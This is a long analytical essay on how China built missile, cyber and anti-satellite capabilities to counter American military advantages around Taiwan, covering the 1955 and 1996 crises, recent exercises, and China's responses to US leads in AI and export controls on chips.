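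The word was used so broadly that it may never have had a technical meaning. China-US Focus' *Shashoujian* (2013), by Mark Gabrielson, then a Harvard graduate student, argues this from Johnston's counts and the history of the translation. The US government's translation service had rendered *shashoujian* in at least 15 ways, and one English version of Jiang's August 1999 speech uses "military transformation". PLA writers also applied the word to American weapons such as the F-117 stealth aircraft and the Tomahawk cruise missile. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) reported that American and Chinese nuclear experts who compiled a joint glossary of about 1,000 terms found "assassin's mace" one of the hardest to define. The Pentagon used the phrase in its annual reports on China from fiscal year 2003 to 2009 and then dropped it. Gabrielson thinks American analysts had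 mistaken loose shorthand for a strategic discovery.

He probably overstates his case. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked from Chinese military books and leaders' chronologies, told the ChinaTalk podcast that China drew up a five-year defence plan between the 1995 and 1996 exercises. The plan gave prominent attention to conventional missiles and *shashoujian* weapons, which were mainly missile systems. Planners were thus using the idiom to label their funding priorities. This reading explains Jiang's speeches and the approved projects without assuming a separate class of weapons. It also fits the 2002 definition by Yang Zhibo, an air force colonel, who wrote that *shashoujian* were whatever weapons and methods the PLA needed to win future high-technology wars.

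### Los Angeles and Taipei

The weapons were meant to address a problem that General Xiong Guangkai had touched on in January 1996, when he told Charles Freeman that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than Taipei. Xiong meant that the United States could no longer threaten China with nuclear weapons over Taiwan, because China could now strike back and Taiwan was not worth the loss of an American city. Many Americans later took his remark as a threat to destroy Los Angeles.

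The same reasoning applied to China. Chinese leaders cared more about Beijing and Shanghai than about keeping two carrier groups away from Taiwan, so Washington had little reason to believe they would start a nuclear war to stop the ships. China's nuclear weapons could discourage American nuclear threats but could not keep out the US Navy, which arrived two months after Xiong spoke.

The remark also left out part of what Washington thought was at stake. Gunness and Saunders found that Chinese policymakers believed they had higher stakes and more resolve over Taiwan than the United States, but did not fully understand how America's regional interests and alliances would affect its decisions. Those alliances were one reason Washington sent the carriers.

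Cunningham uses the term "limited war dilemma" for the problem a nuclear-armed state faces when it wants to use or threaten force against another nuclear state without setting off a nuclear war. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), she writes that most states in this position have chosen one of two solutions. Some build conventional forces strong enough to win outright, as the United States did after the Cold War. Others, such as Pakistan and Russia, threaten to use nuclear weapons first.

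China was poorly placed to rely on either conventional forces or nuclear threats. *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* describes how Zhang Wannian warned of the PLA's conventional weakness and tight budgets, which meant that catching up would take decades. Zhu Guangya, who had overseen the design of China's nuclear weapons, doubted that threatening to use them first would work against a nuclear-armed opponent. China had also pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and only the civilian leadership could change that policy.

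In the early 2000s, officers and experts debated adding conditions to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham found leaked teaching materials from the missile force that covered ways to signal a lower nuclear threshold but contained no plan for nuclear strikes if the opponent ignored the signals. One missile officer considered in his dissertation whether China might explode a nuclear weapon in space if a war over Taiwan went badly.

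### Strategic substitution

According to Cunningham, China responded by threatening severe damage with non-nuclear weapons while keeping its nuclear forces for retaliation alone. She calls this strategic substitution. It begins when a crisis exposes a "leverage deficit", meaning that leaders realise they would have to back down or lose if the same dispute arose again. The top leader then orders the military to find a remedy. Officers and defence scientists reject options that are too slow or that the opponent would not believe, and recommend what remains. The leader approves it, and the PLA decides how to organise and control the new weapon.

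To substitute for nuclear threats, a weapon must be able to do large-scale damage that the opponent cannot easily prevent, and its use must cross a threshold that both sides would otherwise respect in a limited war. It must also raise the risk of nuclear war through its technical links to nuclear forces. For example, an attack on a satellite might blind an opponent that relies on it for warning of nuclear attack. Cunningham finds that conventional missiles, offensive cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons meet these conditions, but AI does not because it is a general-purpose technology.

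If China cut the power to part of an American city during a war over Taiwan, the president could continue the war with conventional weapons or a cyberattack, or he could use nuclear weapons. China would have raised the risk of nuclear war but left the decision to start one to Washington. This kind of threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one because it would do less damage, but the opponent may also find that damage easier to bear.

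Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, doubted that turning off the lights in Texas would work. He compared the idea with Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor, when its leaders hoped a heavy blow would make Americans want peace. Cunningham accepts that nobody knows, and thinks the uncertainty is part of what makes the threat frightening. She also says the prospect of such attacks might make Washington cautious before a war but would do less once Americans were fighting.

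### Which crisis led to which weapon

Cunningham links China's conventional missiles to the Taiwan Strait crisis, and its cyber and anti-satellite weapons to the Belgrade bombing. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, she dated the missile decision to December 1995. China planned a larger, more accurate, longer-range missile force that could threaten American forces in the region as well as Taiwan.

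That date is three months before Clinton sent the carriers. *The Logic of Strategic Substitution* (Kania, 2025), a review of the book, says the carriers made Chinese leaders acutely aware of their weakness. The carriers may have confirmed the missile decision or increased its funding, but they cannot have caused it.

The missiles also fit the idea of a leverage deficit least well. Cunningham says the crisis showed Chinese leaders that the United States would intervene, yet in January 1996 PLA officers were still telling Freeman that it lacked the will. By December 1995 the leaders had seen six missiles frighten Taiwan, and Cunningham reports that the military judged such firings a good way to deter independence and keep the Americans out. China's interest in missiles therefore looks more like an effort to build on a success than to fix a weakness.

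The missile force also had an older, institutional origin. In the 1980s, China developed short-range conventional missiles to sell in the Middle East, and the United States pressed it to cancel the exports. The Second Artillery, which then operated only nuclear missiles, feared it would have no role in a local war and offered to take over the missiles. According to Cunningham, a base commander said his whole force would face shame and humiliation if it could not help.

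Cunningham's theory works best for cyber operations. The PLA had studied what it called "computer virus weapons" since the Gulf War but did not pursue them for nearly a decade, so the technology alone cannot explain the decision to do so. After the Belgrade bombing, Jiang demanded new sources of leverage, and Zhang Wannian passed the order on. Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and concluded that the planned missile force would not be enough. They noticed that Serbian militias had defaced NATO's web pages, which was crude but cheap and quick. *Strategic Substitution* (Cunningham 2022), the article that preceded the book, also starts from the Belgrade bombing rather than the carriers.

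The anti-satellite decision is harder to connect to one event. Cunningham infers from Jiang's speeches that he made it between late 2000 and late 2002, 18 months to three and a half years after the bombing. In April 2001, during that period, an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, causing another serious crisis. The motive is clearer. Chinese authors wrote that threats against satellites were more credible than nuclear threats because they were flexible, aimed at military targets and did not kill anyone directly.

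In the ChinaTalk interview, Cunningham said that without the crises China might still have modernised its conventional forces but not invested in these particular means of pressure. Michael Horowitz, a Penn professor and former Pentagon official who co-hosted the interview, suspected that some other incident would have had a similar effect, given China's rise and repeated displays of American power. Cunningham answered that political crises, more than American weapons, had created the urgent demand for ways to deter the United States. She thinks Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 could have revealed a new leverage deficit, but she cannot confirm that Chinese leaders saw it that way.

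Doshi's account differs from Cunningham's mainly in timing. He sees a steady strategy against American power from the end of the Cold War, while she sees two periods of urgency. The submarine purchases support Doshi, and the late start of the cyber and anti-satellite programmes supports Cunningham. Neither gives the main role to the American carriers sent in March 1996.

### The anti-satellite test of January 2007

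Around 2005, China shone lasers at an American reconnaissance satellite, a technique that can dazzle optical sensors without destroying the satellite. On 11 January 2007, it destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. *Assassin's Maces (杀手锏, Shashoujian)*, an entry in a company's online glossary, puts the altitude at 865 kilometres and the trackable debris at more than 3,000 pieces. The entry is a weak source, but both figures match those commonly cited.

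At that height a fragment travels at about 7.4 kilometres a second and circles the Earth roughly 14 times a day. The air is too thin to bring most of the pieces down quickly, so they endanger every country's satellites, including China's, for decades. The test drew international criticism.

The anti-satellite test was better evidence of what China could do in a war than the reported missile shots at a moving ship in 2020. An opponent can calculate a satellite's path in advance, and few satellites carry enough fuel to keep changing it, so hitting one's own satellite is fairly similar to hitting someone else's. But the test showed only that China could reach low orbit, and the American GPS satellites, which guide many precision weapons, orbit much higher, at about 20,000 kilometres.

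Larry Moore judged after the test that China was most likely developing its anti-satellite capability as an "assassin's mace" for use against a technologically superior enemy. The American military relied on a small number of large, expensive satellites, and China had far fewer satellites to lose.

### Which bets paid off

Cunningham calls strategic substitution a successful stopgap because it gave China some leverage while its conventional forces were still weak. She says its main limitation is that no serious crisis has tested it. Without such a test, the evidence is limited to how the United States reacted to each weapon and how much of that weapon's early value remains.

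The missiles have been the most successful of these weapons. They now threaten airfields and ships across the western Pacific, and the growth of China's missile force was one reason the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The treaty had barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so China now faces the possibility of such American missiles in Asia. As China's missiles became more accurate, PLA writings stopped listing economic targets and concentrated on radars, missile defences, airfields and ships. This change makes the missiles more useful for fighting a war and less like the substitute for nuclear threats that Cunningham describes.

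Cyber operations have a more doubtful record. They suited China when it had few computers and the United States depended on them, but by about 2010 China depended on computers too. Different parts of the PLA had been running their own operations with little supervision, so leaders risked retaliation for attacks they had not ordered. From 2012 the PLA rewrote its doctrine, and at the end of 2015 it put its cyber units under one command. Chinese analysts have since studied Russia's disappointing cyberattacks on Ukraine to judge whether such operations are useful for coercion.

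China is still investing in ways to apply pressure short of nuclear threats. In 2023 American agencies and companies exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into systems controlling energy and water supplies in the United States. According to Kania, Chinese officials later appeared to admit responsibility to surprised American counterparts and to link the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. They did not make clear whether they meant to punish Washington or deter it. China has never publicly shut down another country's infrastructure, and Cunningham finds it odd that a government would rely on a threat it has not demonstrated. Horowitz is less surprised, because an attacker who uses hidden access to a network usually loses it.

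The value of anti-satellite weapons has fallen the most, at least in theory. If the American military depended on five satellites, destroying four would remove 80 percent of its capacity, but if it used 200 small ones, losing four would remove only 2 percent. The United States has begun switching to large groups of small satellites, although Horowitz cautioned in 2025 that much of the change was still to come. China, meanwhile, has put more than 500 reconnaissance satellites into orbit and needs them to find carriers, so it would now lose much more in a space war than it would have in 2007. Cunningham reports that in the past five years Chinese strategists have also begun to worry that such a war could turn nuclear.

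China has also expanded its nuclear arsenal much faster since 2019, which raises the question of whether its leaders still trust the substitutes. Cunningham has found little evidence that they now favour using nuclear weapons first. She attributes the expansion to changes in who influences nuclear strategy inside China and to a wish to ensure it can retaliate. Kania thinks Beijing is pursuing substitutes, a larger nuclear force and conventional superiority at once. She suggests that if money becomes scarce, what Chinese leaders keep funding will show which they value most.

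## How long the American advantage lasted

China has twice built a weapon to offset an American advantage near Taiwan, and the time each took gives a rough idea of how long such an advantage lasts. American leaders threatened to use nuclear weapons during a crisis over Taiwan's offshore islands in 1954 and 1955. Mao Zedong decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb, and China tested one on 16 October 1964, nine years and nine months later. Clinton sent the two carrier groups in March 1996. Fourteen years and nine months later, in December 2010, Admiral Robert Willard, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that China's anti-ship ballistic missile had reached the equivalent of initial operational capability, the point at which a force has a first usable version of a weapon.

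Each interval changes by years depending on which event counts as the shock and which as the answer.

### The threats of 1955 and the bomb

In September 1954 the PLA began shelling Jinmen (Quemoy), an island a few kilometres off Fujian that the Nationalists still held. In December Washington signed a defence treaty with Taiwan that left out the islands along the mainland coast, and on 18 January 1955 Chinese troops captured one of these, Yijiangshan. RealClearHistory's *Nuclear Brinksmanship in Taiwan Strait* (2016) gives the dates for what followed. On 29 January Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, authorising the president to defend Taiwan and related territory. In February Winston Churchill advised against using atomic weapons to defend Jinmen and Mazu. On 10 March Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that Americans had to be prepared for possible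 nuclear strikes on China. Within a week he and President Eisenhower were discussing the possibility in public, and Eisenhower compared atomic weapons to bullets.

Sputnik International (2015), a Russian state news service, gives the usual date of 15 January 1955 for the meeting at which Mao ordered a bomb, with or without Soviet help. It adds that he had asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for nuclear weapons secrets in 1954 and been refused. The public threats of March 1955 came two months after the meeting, so they could not have caused the decision. The carriers likewise came three months after the missile decision that Cunningham dates to December 1995.

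Earlier American threats may have led China to seek the bomb. Washington hinted at nuclear use during the Korean War, and in January 1954 Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation" against communist attacks. But Chansoria (2013), writing for an Indian military think tank, suggests that the beliefs Mao's generation brought to power might have led China to build the bomb even without the crises. Mao did not want to seem frightened. On 28 January 1955 he discussed a possible American atomic war over Taiwan with the Finnish ambassador, in a conversation published in his selected works as *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955).

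The ten-year interval runs from the decision to the first test, so it leaves out the time China needed to build a working deterrent. China exploded its 1964 device on a tower, first fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, and did not deploy missiles able to reach the whole continental United States until about 1981. General Xiong Guangkai made his remark about Los Angeles 41 years after Mao's order.

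The interval also depended on Soviet help, which the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists as covering uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles. The historians Shen Zhihua and Yafeng Xia, who used Chinese and Russian archives, argue that Khrushchev agreed to nuclear cooperation in 1954 only because he needed Mao's support in a power struggle at home. In June 1959 he withdrew a promise to deliver a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists. China finished the work alone, during and after a famine. China was poor, but it had generous foreign help for about half of the ten years, so its record would be an unreliable guide to how long a country without help would take.

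### What Beijing did while it was weak

In April 1955 Premier Zhou Enlai offered to negotiate with the United States, and the shelling stopped soon afterwards. American officials concluded that their nuclear threats had worked. Evidence from Chinese and Soviet archives casts doubt on this, because Chinese leaders do not appear to have planned the wider war the threats were meant to prevent. China had also gained territory, since the Nationalists had abandoned the Dachen islands, north of Taiwan, in February with the help of the US Navy.

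Three years later, still without a bomb, Mao started another crisis. On 23 August 1958 the PLA began a huge bombardment of Jinmen and tried to cut off its garrison's supplies. The United States sent more carriers, gave Nationalist pilots Sidewinder air-to-air missiles and escorted supply ships most of the way to the island. American military planners had assumed they would use nuclear weapons early, but Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional ones. Mao ordered his gunners to avoid hitting American ships. In October China announced a ceasefire, then resumed shelling on odd-numbered days only, a ritual that lasted until 1979.

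China, the weaker side, took a large risk in 1958, though it tried to fight only the Nationalists. The bombardment caught Moscow off guard, and the Wilson Center treats it as the beginning of the end of Soviet nuclear aid. China's failure to hand over a captured Sidewinder missile further strained relations with Moscow. Without the crisis, the Soviet specialists might have stayed longer and China might have built its bomb sooner.

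The United States could have tried to stop China's nuclear programme by force. In 1963 Kennedy's officials sounded out the Soviet Union about action against it. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites. A country trying to catch up after a shock is in danger until it has a response, and China got through this period partly because its opponents chose to wait.

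China behaved more cautiously towards Taiwan after 1996. It fired no more ballistic missiles into the waters around the island for 26 years, even though it was far stronger than in 1958. Its policy included both Hu Jintao's advice in 2004 not to be afraid to wait and the Anti-Secession Law of March 2005, which committed China to "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan seceded or peaceful unification became impossible. China was more assertive in the South China Sea, where it took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and began building military bases on reefs in late 2013.

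Weakness alone therefore cannot explain China's restraint. In 1958 China had a smaller economy to protect, almost no trade with the United States and a leader who liked confrontation, whereas in 2004 it wanted American markets and its leaders believed their position would improve with time.

### The fifteen years after the carriers

Willard, giving an American estimate of the Chinese weapon, said it was about equivalent to an American system at that stage and that he expected China to keep testing it for several more years. The earliest claimed hit on a moving ship came in August 2020, almost 25 years after Cunningham's date of December 1995. The interval is less than twelve years if it runs from the Belgrade bombing of May 1999, when Henley thinks planning for a war with the United States began in earnest, to Willard's interview.

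Other weapons threatened carriers sooner. The first *Sovremenny* destroyer reached China in early 2000, and in October 2006 a Chinese diesel submarine surfaced within a few miles of the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* near Okinawa. It was embarrassing that the Americans had apparently not noticed the submarine until then, but a submarine that happens to be in the right place does not replace a system that can find a carrier when needed.

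The American advantage outlasted the missile's arrival. In November 2007, after China refused the *Kitty Hawk* a port visit to Hong Kong, the ship sailed home to Japan through the Taiwan Strait. Eleven years after the crisis, the US Navy could still do what Clinton's officials had thought too provocative in March 1996. The fifteen-year figure measures the time until an American commander first had to treat the threat as real. American superiority declined gradually, beginning close to the Chinese coast.

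### How Washington used the time

The Pentagon's defence review of September 2001, which officials had largely written before the attacks of that month, warned of opponents who would try to deny American forces access to a region. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then took most of the money and attention. In 2009 Defence Secretary Robert Gates ended production of the F-22, the fighter best suited to a war with China, at 187 aircraft, far fewer than the Air Force wanted.

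The first programme aimed directly at the Chinese system began in September 2009, thirteen years after the crisis, when the heads of the Navy and Air Force agreed to develop Air-Sea Battle. The concept was to break the kill chain by disrupting the enemy's sensors and communications, destroying its launchers and defeating the missiles that still got through. Critics objected that destroying launchers meant bombing the Chinese mainland, which could lead to nuclear war. Others, especially in the Army, saw it as a bid for money by the two services. In January 2015 the Pentagon merged it into a broader plan, the Joint Concept for Access and Maneuver in the Global Commons, and public discussion largely ended.

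In November 2014, Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a larger effort, which his deputy, Robert Work, called the Third Offset Strategy. The first offset had used nuclear weapons to make up for larger Soviet forces in the 1950s, and the second had used precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. The third would rely on autonomous systems and AI, and Chinese strategists noticed the plan. The label gradually fell out of use after Work left in 2017, but the Pentagon kept parts of the strategy, including an office in Silicon Valley for buying commercial technology and Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video.

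Replicator had the most specific target. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and vessels within 18 to 24 months, to counter China's advantage in numbers. Reports in 2025 suggested that only hundreds had arrived by the deadline. The Pentagon moved the remaining work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

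The three names lasted about five, three and two years. Some of the work continued after the names were dropped, and other projects produced weapons that reached the region, such as the Typhon missile launcher that the Army took to the Philippines in 2024. But China's missile programme kept its purpose under Jiang, Hu and Xi Jinping, while American programmes tended to depend on the officials who had started them. *China* (Kakutani and Zhang 2026), a Heritage Foundation assessment, cites reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made preventing a quick Chinese seizure of Taiwan the Pentagon's "sole pacing scenario" only in 2025, 29 years after the carriers sailed.

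### How analysts score the balance

The most systematic measure of the lost advantage is *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard*, which Eric Heginbotham and colleagues published in 2015 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compares the two sides in nine areas of conventional warfare, plus nuclear forces, in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017, for possible wars over Taiwan and the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. In 1996 the United States had a commanding lead in the air and at sea. Heginbotham and his colleagues expected that by 2017 China would have the edge near Taiwan in attacking air bases and surface ships, though American submarines could still sink a large part of an invasion fleet. The American lead held up better around the Spratlys. The researchers predicted that American dominance would retreat over the following five to fifteen years, a period that runs to 2030.

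That was a forecast, made before China had the satellites and missiles it has now. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 is more recent, though it describes Chinese forces rather than rating both sides. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) notes that the report calls the buildup "historic". *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026), in War on the Rocks, sums up the report's theme as "simultaneous disruption and progress". The Pentagon thinks China is still advancing towards its military goals for 2027 despite purges of its generals. But it thinks the PLA would struggle to coordinate strikes between its services, and to assess the damage, as quickly as a war would require.

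Heginbotham returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026). It examines whether the PLA is ready for battle at sea, in the air and on land, drawing on the accounts of American, Japanese, Indian, Taiwanese and other personnel who have encountered it. The title refers to the worry that a force without a recent war has gone soft, and the concluding chapter is about exploiting the PLA's weaknesses. Since 2015 the emphasis has moved from how many missiles and aircraft China has to how well it could use them. Earlier in 2026, Brookings asked three specialists in *Who holds the advantage?* where the United States still has an absolute military advantage. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, from the US Air Force's Air University, describes the days of unquestioned superiority as "ending if not already over".

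Spending supports a more cautious reading. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) publicised an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026), the group estimated that China bought $158 billion of equipment in 2024, against $152 billion for the United States, and had been ahead since 2022. The estimate adjusts for lower Chinese prices, a method other researchers dispute, and Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute said it exaggerated the threat. Total American military spending was still far higher in 2025, at $954 billion to China's $336 billion, but American forces are spread around the world, while most of China's are near home.

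### March 1996 and August 2022

The nearest thing to a repeat of the crisis came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei.

| | March 1996 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles fired | 4 | 11, by Taiwan's count |
| Where they went | Two zones near Keelung and Kaohsiung | Zones around the island, several of them over Taiwan, and five into Japan's exclusive economic zone |
| Closure areas | Two missile zones, then areas at each end of the strait | Six, then seven, surrounding the island |
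| American carriers | Two sent; *Independence* about 230 miles southeast of Taiwan | One, *Ronald Reagan*, in the Philippine Sea, partly southeast of Taiwan |
| American warships in the strait afterwards | No carrier | Two cruisers, on 28 August |

The missile paths changed most. In 2022 China fired missiles over the island, four of them by Japan's estimate, something it had apparently planned and then dropped in 1996. Taiwan's government said they were too high to be dangerous. Many accounts call these the first Chinese missiles to fly over Taiwan, but they were not if Scobell is right that one crossed the outskirts of Taipei in 1996.

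In 2022 the American carrier stayed in much the same part of the ocean as in 1996, so its position is weak evidence that Chinese missiles had pushed the US Navy back. Shalikashvili had wanted distance in 1996, even though China could not find a carrier then. Washington's signals differed more clearly. In 1996 it brought a second carrier from the Persian Gulf and took many journalists aboard the first. In 2022 it kept the *Reagan* in the area longer than planned and postponed a routine test of a Minuteman nuclear missile to avoid raising tension. The cruisers *Antietam* and *Chancellorsville* went through the strait 18 days after the Chinese exercise ended.

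Better Chinese weapons are one possible reason for this restraint. Another is that the Biden administration had not wanted Pelosi to go and, unlike Clinton's, did not have eight months of mild responses to make up for. These reasons are hard to separate, but Gunness and Saunders describe how decisions like this change now that the PLA can do far more than stage a show of force. They expect warnings to be late and ambiguous, while a president faces more serious consequences and more pressure to move forces early.

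### Exercises from 2022 to 2026

China has held several large exercises around Taiwan since then. The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025) counts the one in December 2025 as the sixth since Pelosi's visit, and others count eight. The totals differ because some exercises were small and others had no name. The exercise most relevant to the carriers took place in December 2024, when China deployed more than 90 ships, some of them in two lines east of Taiwan. Ships there would be in the way of an American force coming to help. A Taiwanese official thought the planning had taken about 70 days, longer than the political event that supposedly provoked the exercise.

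The December 2025 exercise, Justice Mission 2025, came less than two weeks after Washington announced an $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan. The PLA practised blockading Keelung and Kaohsiung, the ports near which it had fired missiles in 1996. It fired 27 rockets into the sea, some close to Taiwan's 24-nautical-mile line, but none over the island. It said publicly that it meant to deter forces outside the island chain. *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes a planned coast guard cordon across both entrances to the strait and around the island's east side. It warns that such an exercise could become an attack within minutes because forces would already be in place. President Trump said he was not worried, because China had held naval exercises there for twenty years.

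In 2026 Chinese pressure on Taiwan shifted from the air to the sea. From January to early November, Taiwan counted 2,335 Chinese military aircraft nearby, about 49 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește* (2026), which cites the Spanish news agency EFE. Ship numbers rose. In June China's newest carrier, the *Fujian*, sailed through the strait, according to ABC News' *China’s newest aircraft carrier sails through the Taiwan Strait* (2026). Over the summer China sent dozens of coast guard ships to the waters east of Taiwan.

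American ships were less visible. *As allies boost Taiwan Strait transits* (Wang, 2026) reported in May that allies were sending more warships through the strait while Washington changed its own pattern of transits. The USS *Charleston* sailed near a disputed shoal in the South China Sea in October, more than a year after the last known American operation of that kind there, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing sends naval forces to monitor US warship*.

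China did not announce its largest exercise of the year. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that in early November China assembled more than 100 vessels from three regional commands, a bigger deployment than Justice Mission (Straits Times, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*). The vessels rehearsed attacks on foreign militaries and Taiwanese cities, and a submarine fired an intercontinental missile into the Chinese mainland. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, called the operations in the western Pacific "area denial" drills. The official who spoke to Reuters compared China to "a robber hiding a gun in the pocket of a coat", who frightens the bank teller without setting off the alarm. Most of this account comes from Taiwanese officials, who have an interest in attracting foreign attention, though a foreign intelligence source also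 described the drills as deliberate.

Two weeks later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, and told him to do the "right thing" on Taiwan, Hindustan Times' *Xi warns US of major setbacks in ties* reported. Trump had already held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he regarded as a bargaining chip, according to Mediafax's *SUA estimează că o invazie chineză în Taiwan este puțin probabilă*. Beijing had sought to restrict American support for Taiwan since the 1995–96 crisis, and this time it got the arms package delayed without firing missiles.

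In March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. Mediafax reports that purges have left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled by active members. In an Asia Society study summarised in World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*, David Finkelstein, a retired US Army officer, listed six possible reasons for Beijing's restraint. One is the risk of American intervention. The others are that China's leaders still prefer peaceful unification, think time is on their side, believe their present pressure is working, fear the political consequences of defeat and doubt how well the PLA would fight. The list is not ranked, and several of the reasons could change after Taiwan's presidential election in 2028. Some American officials think Beijing might consider force then if the DPP wins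 again.

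## China's reactions so far to American leads in AI and chips

The PLA began preparing for an American military lead in AI before the United States had one, when its officers studied the Pentagon's plans for such a lead in the Third Offset Strategy of 2014. Beijing has since had to deal with firmer American leads in chips and AI models. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and Washington has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software.

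Washington moved no forces towards China in any of these cases, so Beijing had no obvious military action to give up. If the American leads restrained Beijing, the evidence would have to be in smaller decisions, such as retaliation it withheld or limits it accepted. China's counter-mobilization is much easier to find, but its causes are as hard to separate as those of the military buildup after 1996.

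### AlphaGo and "intelligentized" warfare

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, written in 2017 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the main early account of the PLA's interest in AI. Kania found that American programmes had strongly influenced the PLA's first ideas about AI, and that the subject became urgent after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go has far more possible positions than any computer can search, and Chinese strategists have long compared it with war. The result suggested to PLA officers that a machine might one day plan a campaign better than a commander.

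In May 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China. Two months later the Chinese government issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and turn China into the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. It also called for civilian and military researchers to share their work.

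AlphaGo's victories seem to have raised the priority of an AI policy that China already had, much as the American carriers did with military modernisation. The government had named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, and it had probably begun drafting its three-year plan for the industry, issued in May 2016, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The dates therefore only partly support the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who later called the victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

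The PLA's name for the kind of war it expected is *zhinenghua*, translated as "intelligentized". Chinese military theory describes three stages of warfare. In mechanised warfare, forces win through engines and firepower. In "informatized" warfare, networks connect sensors to weapons, and the side with better information has the advantage, though people still make the decisions. In intelligentized warfare, algorithms combine the data, recommend or choose actions, and direct unmanned weapons, so the side that decides faster has the advantage. Some of the PLA thinkers Kania read expected a "battlefield singularity", when machines decide too fast for people to keep up and commanders have to hand some decisions over to them.

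Kania found that PLA writers saw AI as a new field in which the Americans had no settled lead and China could move ahead. This was a more ambitious aim than that of the assassin's mace weapons. Xi Jinping called for faster development of military "intelligentization" at the October 2017 party congress, and repeated the theme at the next congress in 2022.

The PLA's purchasing records are the best recent evidence of how it has responded to American leads in AI and chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that China awarded to more than 1,500 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three quarters of the suppliers that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership, so the PLA is buying from well beyond the old arms industry. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year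 mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In February, the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Nobody outside has checked the claim, and the assessments could be wrong however fast the system produced them.

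Chinese specialists doubt that the PLA can use everything it seeks to buy through tenders. An earlier CSET study by Sam Bresnick, based on dozens of Chinese journal articles, found defence experts worried that the PLA lacked good military data, secure networks and reliable ways to test AI systems. Some feared that AI would make a crisis harder to control. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the PLA wants AI so that it can act faster than its opponents. He warns that without clear limits on what machines may decide, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machines' recommendations.

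### The chip controls and what China built

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them. The department justified the rules by saying that China used such chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions.

Washington has since tightened and loosened the controls several times, and China has usually answered with controls on minerals.

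| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Licences for graphite exports, after similar rules for gallium and germanium in August |
| December 2024 | Limits on advanced memory chips and more equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
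| April 2025 | High tariffs, and licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Licences for exports of seven rare earths |
| July–September 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, then limits extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Regulators discourage purchases of Nvidia chips |
| October–November 2025 | Lower tariffs, and the subsidiaries rule suspended | Much wider rare-earth controls, suspended within weeks along with the December 2024 ban |
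| December 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip allowed under licence | Few orders |
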